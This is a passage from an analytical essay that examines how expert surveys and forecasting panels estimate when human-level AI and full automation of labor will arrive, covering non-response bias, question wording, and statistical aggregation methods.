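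The vague invitation helps less because, although it doesn't mention risk, it describes the survey as being about the future of AI progress. Researchers who find talk of human-level AI exciting or silly can tell that the survey may be about that, and can decide on that basis whether to respond.

The finding about people who had thought little about the topic is also somewhat less persuasive because the question was about social impacts. A researcher may never think about those impacts and still have strong opinions on how fast AI is advancing. The same test for dates would be to compare the HLMI forecasts of people who care about forecasting AI with those of people who don't.

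There is also a statistical difference. People tend to estimate small probabilities with round numbers such as 5%, and so many do this that the median can stay at 5% even if the mix of respondents changes. In Grace's worst case, the 45th and 50th percentiles were the same answer. The HLMI date, by contrast, comes from an average of all respondents' curves, so any change in who answers will move it.

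If the 15% who answered in 2023 gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 on average, and the other 85% would have said 40%, the average for everyone invited would have been 0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 40%, or 41.5%. The average curve rises by about two percentage points a year between 2027 and 2047, so a shortfall of 8.5 points would put the 50% date at least four years after 2047. None of Grace's checks would detect a difference of this size.

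The one check that bears directly on dates points in the opposite direction. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds, people who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than people who took theirs in North America. In 2016 the first group expected it in about 30 years and the second in about 74. Since researchers who studied in Asia are also less likely to answer, a representative sample would give an earlier date, but the correction is small. If half of those invited had studied in Asia, they would make up 42% of those who answered. If they put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 60% and everyone else put it at 43%, correcting the shares would raise the average by about 1.4 points and move the expected date by less than a year.

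The bias that Grace's team has measured makes HLMI look slightly too far away, but there may be a bias several times larger, in either direction, that it can't measure. An error of a few years would be unsurprising. An error of several decades would require the majority who didn't reply to disagree sharply with colleagues who publish at the same conferences, and nothing in the data suggests that they do. The organisers could reduce the uncertainty by choosing a few hundred non-respondents at random, offering them much more than $50, and comparing their forecasts with everyone else's. This would be even more useful for the December 2024 round, when 90% of those invited did not reply.

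### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used four lists of researchers for their survey of 2012 and 2013, and reported the results for each. Their definition of high-level machine intelligence was looser than the one AI Impacts uses, because the machine only had to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Median date for a 50% chance |
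|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2050 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
| Everyone | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2040 |

People who had attended AGI conferences were 20% of those invited but 42% of those who answered. The Greek association supplied nearly half of the names on the lists but only 15% of the answers. The combined median was 2040, the same as the AGI conference group's, although the other groups all gave dates between 2048 and 2050. When 2040 is quoted as the view of AI experts in 2012, it therefore largely reflects the views of people who had chosen to attend a conference about AGI.

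Still, the groups' estimates are only ten years apart. The most cited authors had no obvious reason to share the enthusiasm of people at the AGI conferences, yet half of those who answered put the even-odds date at 2050 or earlier. A ten-year difference is serious when estimating the date, but the choice of group hardly matters for deciding whether the idea was fringe in 2012, unless the 71 highly cited authors who didn't reply all held the opposite view.

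### Larger surveys and looser ones

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, more than AI Impacts has surveyed. The team wanted to know whether technology companies' priorities and a public debate dominated by a few powerful voices reflected what researchers think.

AI Impacts puts the response rate of a 2025 survey by O'Donovan's team, apparently the same one, at 4%, which implies about 100,000 invitations. Grace complains that the team chose whom to invite by a method that is not transparent, reported no effort to reduce or measure non-response bias, and excluded about 20% of the completed surveys. She runs a rival survey, and her own team later excluded 23% of the answers to its December 2024 round, though for a stated reason. Her point about the response rate still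 stands, because adding respondents reduces random error, which is already below two percentage points in a sample of 4,000, but does not correct for differences between the people who answer and the people who don't.

The survey also provides little evidence about whether AGI is near. Tech Brew (2025), in an article on what appears to be the same survey, reports that 51% of respondents agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI, 24% disagreed, and the rest were neutral. Respondents were not asked when, so a researcher who expects AGI in 2200 could agree with the statement. A journalist who counted the 51% as believing AGI is near would be mistaken, and a higher response rate would not fix the error.

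The Cybernews poll of 103 researchers from October 2026 is at the other extreme. Playtech reports that it was open to people who had published or contributed to papers on AI, including papers that had not been peer reviewed. In the poll, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years, for a total of 66%. The latest AI Impacts round, by comparison, gave an even chance of HLMI by 2042. The sample alone does not explain this difference, because the Cybernews definition requires only that AI perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person, and its respondents had seen almost two more years of progress.

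Experts who say that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough shouldn't automatically be counted as saying it is far off. In the same poll, 52.4% of respondents said that AGI needs one and 66% said that AGI was here or close, so at least 18% must have said both. Either they expect the breakthrough soon or they weren't answering very carefully. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French report on the poll, says that 69.6% thought superintelligence needs a breakthrough. Barfield, a reporter for the news agency AFP, contrasted the predictions of company heads such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic with a survey by AAAI, an association of AI researchers, whose respondents thought that scaling up language models was unlikely to produce AGI. But those respondents were rejecting only one route to AGI, and they may still have believed that researchers would soon find another.

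The expectation that superintelligence is near extends beyond people who went into AI because they believed in it. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, questioned 111 national security practitioners and policymakers, some of them serving in the US government. IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most expect AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence soon after. But few of them can have worked out the date for themselves, and if they took it from AI companies, their agreement adds little to what the companies had already said.

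### Company researchers and academics

Portfolio reports that the team behind AI Impacts' 2024 survey thinks its sample probably underweights researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. A higher response rate wouldn't fix this, since a researcher who works on an unreleased model and publishes nothing about it is never invited.

The interviews by Field, Douglas and Krueger show how these people might have answered. Of their 25 participants, seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies and nine were academics, with the rest from other firms and nonprofits. The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research by steady improvement, while the academics more often saw major obstacles that would require new ideas. Participants also said their colleagues tended to share their views.

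Field and colleagues collected several explanations for the divide. A former company researcher said that people inside the companies have seen firsthand how fast AI has improved, and remember earlier arguments that turned out to be false. Company staff said that their leaders encourage discussion of AI that improves itself. One doctoral student said that raising the subject in a university can get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor called scepticism part of academic culture, and Field and colleagues connect it with decades of unfulfilled promises about AI. Sceptical participants pointed out that companies have investors to impress. Each side can therefore explain away the other's opinion without examining the arguments for it.

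The participants were far from a random sample. Field and colleagues found seven by searching the literature for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops on related topics, and the other ten through professional contacts and by asking participants to recommend people, including people who disagreed with them. This is a sensible way to find researchers with developed opinions. It also means that nearly everyone already had some interest in the idea, which may be why only two clearly dismissed the possibility that AI could recursively improve itself. Field and colleagues make no claim about a consensus in the field.

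If company researchers are a small share of all AI researchers, including them in proportion to their numbers would change the AI Impacts date little, however strongly they disagree with everyone else. Suppose that they make up 5% of the field, that the survey misses them entirely, and that they would give HLMI an 80% chance by 2042 when everyone else gives it 50%. Including them would raise the average to 51.5%, which would bring the date forward by only about a year.

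Readers who think company researchers know something the others don't, or who think they are biased, should look at their answers separately, because even in a perfect random sample, other researchers would far outnumber them. The two groups of readers disagree about whether access to unreleased systems is worth more than independence from the companies selling them, and a larger survey wouldn't settle that.

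National differences are harder to interpret. A Chinese professor told Field and colleagues that people in China think an intelligence explosion is impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies mainly want to make money from applications. Participants with European experience described similar doubts in Germany and Britain. Yet in the AI Impacts surveys, researchers educated in Asia expect HLMI sooner. The two findings may be compatible, since many people who took a first degree in Asia now work elsewhere, and one can expect machines to match human workers without expecting them to set off an explosion of further progress. If the findings conflict, the surveys deserve more weight because they record what hundreds of people said about their own views, while the interviews record a few people's impressions of their colleagues.

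### Do people who expect success enter the field?

Sarma and colleagues list over-representation of optimists as a known weakness of expert surveys. Some of it may arise long before anyone is invited to take a survey. Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested that optimists are more likely to join AI companies, and they may also be more likely to go into AI research.

Even a moderate preference among people who expect AGI soon for joining companies that are trying to build it can greatly skew a survey of those companies' staff. Suppose that 10% of computer science students expect AGI within 20 years, and that these students are five times as likely as the others to join such a company. They would make up 36% of its recruits. A survey on the recruits' first day would find more than three times the share of believers found among the students, even though nobody had learned anything new about AI.

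There is some evidence that this happens. Company researchers told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave academia for the leading companies. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, which Portfolio cites, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of US adults. This gap could arise because hopeful people go into AI, or because people become hopeful by working on AI and understanding it better than the public does. People can also be hopeful about a technology's effects without expecting it soon.

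This selection effect is probably weaker among the researchers AI Impacts contacts than among company staff. A person can publish at NeurIPS on translation or medical images without having any opinion about superintelligence, and machine learning has offered interesting problems and good salaries whether or not AGI is coming. Some selection may also work the other way, if people who think AGI is close and dangerous refuse to help build it.

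Separating selection from learning would require asking people when they expect AGI before they join a company and again a few years later. If recruits already expect it soon and hardly change their minds, the difference between companies and universities is mostly selection. If they start with the same expectations as their classmates and later come to expect AGI sooner, they have learned something, or at least absorbed the opinions around them. The former company researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed had mixed views on how clear the path to AGI is, but there were only four, and people leave companies for many reasons.

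Selection could also produce a false trend. In each round, AI Impacts invites researchers who have published recently, so most respondents in 2024 had not taken part in 2016. If 1,000 researchers give HLMI a 40% chance by 2045 and a boom brings in 1,000 newcomers who give it 60%, the average rises to 50% even though no one has changed their mind. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 set off such a boom, and the survey's forecast dates shifted most between the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

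However, newcomers are unlikely to explain that shift. The 2023 round went to people who had published in the previous year, and most of them must have written their papers before ChatGPT came out. Since they were already in the field, most of the 12-year change between the 2022 and 2023 rounds probably came from researchers who revised their forecasts. The field also grew between 2016 and 2022, which would have brought in many newcomers, but the forecast date moved by only a year or two in that time.

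## How wording and statistics change a survey's answer

Even if every AI researcher replied to a survey, the resulting date would depend on how the organisers worded their questions and combined the answers. AI Impacts measures the effect of wording by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of a question, so any large difference between the groups' answers comes from the wording.

### Every task or every occupation

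Some respondents forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast full automation of labor (FAOL), when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The dates by which the average forecast gives each a 50% chance are decades apart.

| Round | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
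| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising. An occupation is a complex task or a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come close. If anything, HLMI looks harder, since some tasks are not part of anyone's job. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi calls HLMI a very high bar and points out that it covers all tasks, not only intellectual ones.

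Both questions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so AI Impacts did not ask when employers would deploy the technology. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which could add decades. Some respondents may have made the same mistake, perhaps because the word "labor" made them think of firms and unions, and this is one possible explanation for the different answers to the two questions.

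Only the HLMI question asks respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so a person who fears a world war might give a later date for FAOL. Figures from Adamczewski's (2024) reanalysis of the 2023 data, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, let us check whether this is enough to explain the gap. The average forecast gives FAOL a 20% chance by 2051 and HLMI more than 50%. If fear of disruption explained the whole difference, respondents would have to see more than a 60% chance of a disruption that prevents full automation by 2051, and it's hard to believe that AI researchers as a group are that pessimistic.

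The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before the FAOL question, respondents forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then do the same for an occupation they expect to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought about when a machine could replace a midwife will have a hard case in mind when she forecasts the automation of all occupations. The HLMI group gets no such prompt and may be picturing typical tasks. If so, the FAOL answers would be better considered, although dwelling on obstacles can also make an event seem further away than it is. AI Impacts could measure the effect of the order by asking half of the FAOL group for the final forecast first.

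Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the cause was still unclear to the team that ran the December 2024 round.

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts has shrunk since 2022, but they aren't clearly converging. In 2022, respondents expected to wait 38 years for HLMI and 142 for FAOL, 3.7 times as long. In 2024, they expected to wait 18 and 74 years, 4.1 times as long. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier while the FAOL date moved 28 years later, which is odd if both questions measure one underlying belief about AI progress.

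People who quote the survey mostly choose the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cite the preprint of the 2023 results. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. Readers who have heard the HLMI date of 2047 have therefore probably not heard the FAOL date of 2116, which came from other AI researchers who were asked a very similar question in the same month.

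### From HLMI to superintelligence

In each round, AI Impacts also asks what would follow human-level AI. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the wording of three such questions, each put to a different group of about 300 people.

One group read an argument for an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. According to the argument, if AI systems did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast in under five years. Respondents said how likely they thought it was that the argument was broadly correct:

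| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 20% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 23% |

A journalist could accurately report either that 53% of researchers give the argument at least a roughly even chance of being right or that only 29% think it likely to be right.

Another group assumed that HLMI exists and estimated the chance that global technological progress would then speed up dramatically, for example by a factor of ten. The median answers were 20% within two years and 80% within thirty.

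The remaining group estimated a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of HLMI and a 60% chance within thirty. Their question was about machines "vastly better than humans at all professions", where "vastly better" meant vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. A machine that did every job only as well as a person, but at a thousandth of the cost, would meet this description without being superintelligent in the usual sense. However, "all professions" includes manual ones, so an AI that far exceeded every scientist but could not install a boiler would not meet it. The 60% could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate for superintelligence in the usual sense.

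Respondents' expectations about what follows HLMI have barely changed since 2016. Of these medians, only the 60% has moved, up from 50%. Over the same seven years, the predicted HLMI date moved 14 years earlier. New AI systems seem to have changed researchers' minds about when machines will match people, but not about what will happen next.

All three questions ask respondents to assume either that HLMI exists or that AI does nearly all research. A person can think a rapid explosion would follow HLMI and still expect neither for a century. Forecasts without such an assumption can be much lower. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. Forecasters' estimates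 rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on projects lasting a month. The study also concerned a threefold acceleration of AI progress, while the AI Impacts questions concern a tenfold acceleration of technology in general, so the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts asks for dates in two ways. Half of the respondents get fixed probabilities and supply the number of years until the milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half get fixed years and supply the probabilities. Each person gets the same format throughout the survey. Adamczewski gives the median answers from 2023:

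| Respondents estimated | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

When respondents were asked for the year in which HLMI would have a 50% chance, the median answer was 20 years away. When they were asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the median answer was 30%, and it reached 50% only when the period was 40 years.

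Suppose we count respondents as a yes if they give HLMI at least an even chance within 20 years. In the fixed-probabilities group, at least half of the respondents put the date for even odds at most 20 years away, so at least half count as a yes. The true share is probably higher, since many people are likely to have chosen a round number like 20. In the fixed-years group, at least half put the chance at 30% or less, so at least half count as a no, as does everyone who answered between 30% and 50%. The same population therefore gives a yes majority in one format and a no majority in the other. The yes majority could also disappear if the cutoff were 19 years, because everyone who answered exactly 20 would then count as a no.

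After curve fitting and averaging, the fixed-probabilities group expected HLMI in 17 years and the fixed-years group in 34. If AI Impacts had used only one format, it would have published a date of about 2040 or 2057 instead of 2047.

The effect also appears for retail salespeople, whose job everyone understands, so the vagueness of HLMI is not the cause. In the fixed-years group, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could do that job by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities group, about 85% of respondents said the chance would reach 50% by 2043 or earlier. Perhaps unsure people give a low probability to any year someone else proposes, but choose fairly near years when they have to name three themselves.

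Neither format is obviously the right one, so a date from either alone should have an error margin of at least a decade. Comparisons between rounds are more reliable because the wording stays nearly the same. Grace and colleagues note that even the 34-year wait in 2023 was shorter than the 37-year wait in 2022 with both formats combined. The combined wait fell by 13 years between those rounds. The 17-year difference between the formats is larger, but it can't explain the fall because both rounds used both formats.

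### How three answers become a curve

A respondent gives only three points, but AI Impacts needs her probability for every year in order to combine her answers with other people's. It therefore fits a gamma curve, which starts at zero today and rises smoothly towards 100%. The chance that the event has happened within t years is

F(t) = 1 / (Γ(k) θ^k) × ∫ x^(k−1) e^(−x/θ) dx, with x running from 0 to t

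Here Γ is a standard mathematical function that makes the curve end at 100%, k controls the curve's shape, and θ stretches it over a longer or shorter time. A computer tries values of k and θ to find the pair that minimizes the sum of squared errors, Σ (pᵢ − F(tᵢ))², where pᵢ is the probability that goes with the respondent's time tᵢ.

Someone who gave the median answers for HLMI would put the chance at 10% within five years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. With k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 years, the curve matches these answers well, giving 10%, 50% and 88%.

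Other people's answers fit less well, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can't pass through every possible set of three points. Adamczewski shows one respondent who put the chance at 90% within 150 years, while the fitted curve puts it at 99.98%. The curve cuts the respondent's 10% chance of a longer wait to 0.02%. The squared-error method allows this because it counts an error from 90% to almost 100% as no worse than one from 50% to 60%.

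Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three points. This hardly changed the combined forecast, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable. Poor curve fitting is a flaw in the published method, but it doesn't explain why analysts' dates differ by decades.

### Averages and medians

To get one curve for the group, AI Impacts takes the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year.

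A few respondents gave enormous numbers for the years until FAOL has a 50% chance, which raised the mean to about 784,000 and made it useless as a summary. The median is unaffected by how extreme those answers are. It also gives the same result whether it is taken over probabilities or over years. If the middle respondent's probability for 2073 is 50%, then the middle respondent's 50% date is 2073.

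The mean and median of experts' probabilities can differ widely. If three experts put the chance of HLMI by some year at 5%, 10% and 90%, the mean is 35% and the median is 10%. In the 2023 data, most respondents give low probabilities for the early years while a few give high ones, so the mean is higher than the median. For distant years, most are nearly certain that HLMI will have arrived while a few remain doubtful, so the mean is lower.

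The mean can be misleading, as it is for full automation of labor (FAOL). When Adamczewski plotted respondents' probabilities for 2080 and 2100, he found one large cluster near zero and another near 100%. The published 50% date of 2116 comes from averaging these groups, and few people in either hold that view. The same method doesn't give an 80% chance until 2843, because the mean can't reach 80% while more than a fifth of respondents stay close to zero, however confident the others are.

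Adamczewski makes two large changes to the published analysis. He pools the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, because he considers them two wordings of one question, and he uses the median instead of the mean. His combined forecast gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The 50% date is 26 years later than the commonly quoted HLMI date from the same survey.

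Most of those 26 years probably come from including the FAOL answers. Adamczewski says his method gives 50% dates very similar to the published ones when he keeps the two questions separate. Using the median mainly brings the 20% and 80% dates closer together.

He admits that some of this is arbitrary. He is moderately confident that pooling the questions is an improvement, but he has very low confidence that using the median is, and he calls the mean a reasonable option. He chose the median because it conveniently gives the same answer in both directions.

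A stronger objection to pooling is that it mixes good answers with bad ones if the FAOL group gave late dates because of the questions that came before, or if the HLMI group gave early ones because they forgot about the hardest tasks. Adamczewski replies that AI Impacts already does this when it pools the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, and that readers will remember a single headline number anyway. His point about consistency is fair, but 2073 is a compromise between two incompatible sets of answers, and few respondents may have had that date in mind.

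His advice on reporting is more persuasive than his date. He recommends reporting two points on the curve instead of one, along with the spread of opinion. The middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere between 1% and 60%. AI Impacts' published margin of error is much narrower because it shows how precisely the survey measured the mean, not how much respondents disagree.

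### Should an extreme forecast count for more?

Suppose two experts put the chance of superintelligence by some year at 1% and 10%. The mean is 5.5%. Another method, the geometric mean of odds, converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), takes the square root of their product and converts the result back into a probability. Here the odds are 0.0101 and 0.111, so the combined odds are about 0.0335, which is a probability of 3.2%.

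Now suppose the more sceptical expert says 0.1% instead of 1%. Adamczewski uses these numbers to show how differently the two methods respond:

| Forecasts | Mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 1.0% |

In the second pair, the sceptic's probability of superintelligence is a tenth of what it was in the first. This hardly changes the combined forecast if it is calculated as an ordinary mean, but lowers it by more than two-thirds if it is calculated as a geometric mean of odds. If a precaution were worthwhile above 3%, the second pair's combined forecast would justify it under the ordinary mean but not under the geometric mean of odds.

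The geometric mean is better if the sceptic has good reason to be so sure, because the ordinary mean discards most of what she knows. But people who give extreme probabilities are often overconfident, and if she is, the geometric mean gives her far too much influence.

The geometric mean of the odds breaks down on the AI Impacts data because many respondents answered 0% or 100%. A single 0% makes the group's forecast zero whatever the others answered, unless someone answered 100%, in which case the result is undefined. An analyst can avoid this by moving extreme answers to a chosen minimum or maximum, but the choice of limits largely determines the result. With limits of 10% and 90%, Adamczewski gets roughly the ordinary mean. Using the ordinary mean for this survey is therefore much like treating anyone who is more than 90% sure, either way, as only 90% sure. That seems too strict for a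 questionnaire in which half of the respondents have to name a year for a 90% chance.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

Ezra Karger and colleagues reported an even larger wording effect in 2023, when they studied estimates of the risk that AI will cause human extinction. Members of the public with college degrees who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. Another group first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

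Critics have asked whether respondents behind the 5% median in the AI Impacts surveys might also believe the risk is far smaller. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace replies that someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% but feels she should enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if all those answers were confused attempts to express tiny chances. Respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of the rest, although they had presumably seen more examples of tiny probabilities. Grace knows of only one observation of the effect, and she adds that answers in the "1 in X" format may not be any more accurate.

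Her reply deals well with the idea that respondents were rounding up, but it is less convincing against the possibility that they had no definite number in mind and let the format guide their answers. A box for a percentage suggests numbers between 1 and 100, and a comparison with lightning suggests numbers in the hundreds of thousands. Karger's team also changed the examples and the format together, so we can't tell which mattered more.

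The AI Impacts surveys show a smaller sign of the same problem. In 2023, the median estimate was 5% for the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and 10% for the chance that this would happen because humans were unable to control AI. Losing control is only one way AI advances could cause this outcome, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, and the more specific scenario may have seemed more believable.

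These effects should matter less for estimates of when HLMI will arrive. The median chance of HLMI within 20 years was 30%, and most people find "1 in 3" as easy to grasp as 33%. The 2% median for FAOL within 20 years is more doubtful, because few people have a feel for the difference between 2% and 0.2%.

### When readers take one answer for another

In March 2016, AAAI polled 193 of its Fellows, researchers honoured for long and significant contributions to AI, for Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records that the poll's only question quoted Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we" would achieve it. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years and 25% never.

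Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away is beyond the foreseeable horizon. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected that he had not asked anyone about a threat. They wrote in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Russell, one of the best-known researchers warning about the danger, had himself answered "more than 25 years". They argued that people worry about climate change that is decades away, and that the same poll could have produced the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

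They also pointed out that the poll agreed with Bostrom's own survey, in which more than half of respondents had said it would take more than 25 years to reach a 50% chance of human-level AI. More than half of the most cited researchers who responded saw at least a 15% chance that its effect on humanity would be bad or extremely bad. Etzioni replied that his article had offered unique data, but he didn't explain how a question about dates could measure beliefs about danger.

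Dafoe and Russell were right about the headline, but the poll is still useful evidence about dates. It is one of the few polls about superintelligence itself, and 92.5% of respondents chose no period before 2041. Like a yes-or-no tally, it can't show how confident they were.

Readers can also mistake a question about methods for a question about dates. In 2025, an AAAI panel on the future of AI research asked whether scaling up current approaches was likely to produce AGI, and 76% of respondents called it unlikely or very unlikely. Suppose one of them sees a 20% chance that scaling alone will produce AGI by 2040 and, if it doesn't, a 50% chance that a new method will do so by then. Her overall forecast for 2040 is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%, so she thinks AGI will probably arrive by 2040 even though she considers scaling unlikely to produce it. The meaning of "current approaches" also changes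 over time, because a method that is new one year may be standard two years later.

The Cybernews poll included both kinds of question. Playtech reports that 52.4% thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and 46.6% thought it already exists or will within two years. Someone could quote the first figure to argue that AGI is far off, or the second to argue that it is near.

The two figures add up to 99%, so it is possible that nobody held both views. But some respondents do seem to have been careless or confused. Another 26.2% thought that current methods might be enough to produce AGI, and only 19.4%, about 20 people, thought that they were enough. Yet about 23 people said that AGI already exists, so at least three of them weren't sure that current methods can produce it.

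Combining answer categories can also change the message. Playtech reports that almost 40% of the researchers want to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes apparently the same poll and reports that more than half favour slowing or stopping it. Both figures can be accurate, because Sandle's includes those who want to stop development.

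Survey organisers sometimes report a result as the answer to a question they didn't ask. According to a commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute had presented the share of its expert panellists expected to choose a scenario as the probability of that scenario, so it reworded the result.

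## Forecasting panels and prediction platforms

AI Impacts mostly hears from different researchers in each round of its survey, so its forecast dates can shift because people changed their minds or because different people replied. A standing panel reduces this uncertainty by questioning the same people repeatedly. In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects forecasts about AI roughly once a month. Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast events and earn a score for accuracy, also lets people revise their predictions.

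### What a panel adds to a survey

In its first survey, LEAP asked how much AI would affect society by 2040, using the forecaster Nate Silver's scale for ranking technologies. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. LEAP repeated the question nine months later, in April and May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

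Newcomers can't have caused that rise, although people who left the panel may have disagreed with those who stayed. The averages also don't show that 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, while 11% lowered it by more than one. Sarma and colleagues suggest that repeated questioning may help separate real changes of mind from noise, and show which experts respond best to new evidence.

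LEAP's questions also have dates and resolution rules, which stop people from arguing afterwards about what they predicted. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters both gave a median 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. This didn't count because Anthropic had already released them. The rule is clear, but it means the forecast doesn't cover every way governments might restrict AI.

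Panelists give written reasons too. Those who expected an early restriction cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that AI had become dangerous enough to prompt one. Those who expected a late restriction argued that voluntary restraint by companies replaces government action. These reasons are more useful than the chosen years alone, because we can look for evidence about whether voluntary restraint makes governments less likely to act.

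LEAP asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions. Superforecasters are a useful comparison because they have a record of accuracy and mostly don't depend on AI for their careers. If they agree with the experts, the experts' views are less likely to be due to professional enthusiasm, though the superforecasters may have taken their own views from the experts.

In the Delphi method, an older kind of repeated survey, experts answer anonymously, see feedback on the group's answers, and then answer again. Sarma and colleagues cite a review of 13 Delphi studies on the future of AI. The method is meant to produce consensus, so agreement in the last round is weaker evidence than the same agreement in the first.

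### Who is on the LEAP panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) explains that FRI looked for experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult. FRI invited highly cited computer scientists and authors of top-rated conference papers, leading economists, people who had worked on major AI models or at well-funded AI companies, and research staff at policy institutions. It also invited people from TIME magazine's lists of influential figures in AI, and let invitees recommend others.

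In total, 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys:

| Group | Experts |
|---|---|
| AI policy | 119 |
| Computer science | 76 |
| AI industry | 76 |
| Economics | 68 |

More than half of them are therefore economists or policy specialists. This mix suits questions about AI's effects on society, but "the median LEAP expert" does not mean the median AI researcher.

The panel also has about 60 superforecasters, most of whom ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence community. The public group has about 1,400 people, mostly highly engaged participants from earlier FRI studies. Not everyone answers every survey. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

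FRI's lists of experts had about 4,000 names, and 339 of those people, roughly 8%, took part. Non-response bias is as much of a concern here as in the AI Impacts surveys, and FRI found signs of it. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many members worry about AI, were 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents. Employees of top AI labs were 18% of those invited but 8% of respondents.

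FRI corrected for this by raking, a standard polling method that weights answers so that the sample matches the invited group on several traits. If FRI had adjusted only for ties to effective altruism, each answer from someone with those ties would have counted for 14/28, or half, and every other answer for 86/72, or about 1.2. Murphy and colleagues report that reweighting barely changed the results, which is good evidence that the results don't depend on the over-representation of effective altruists. Reweighting can't show whether the lab employees who replied think like those who didn't.

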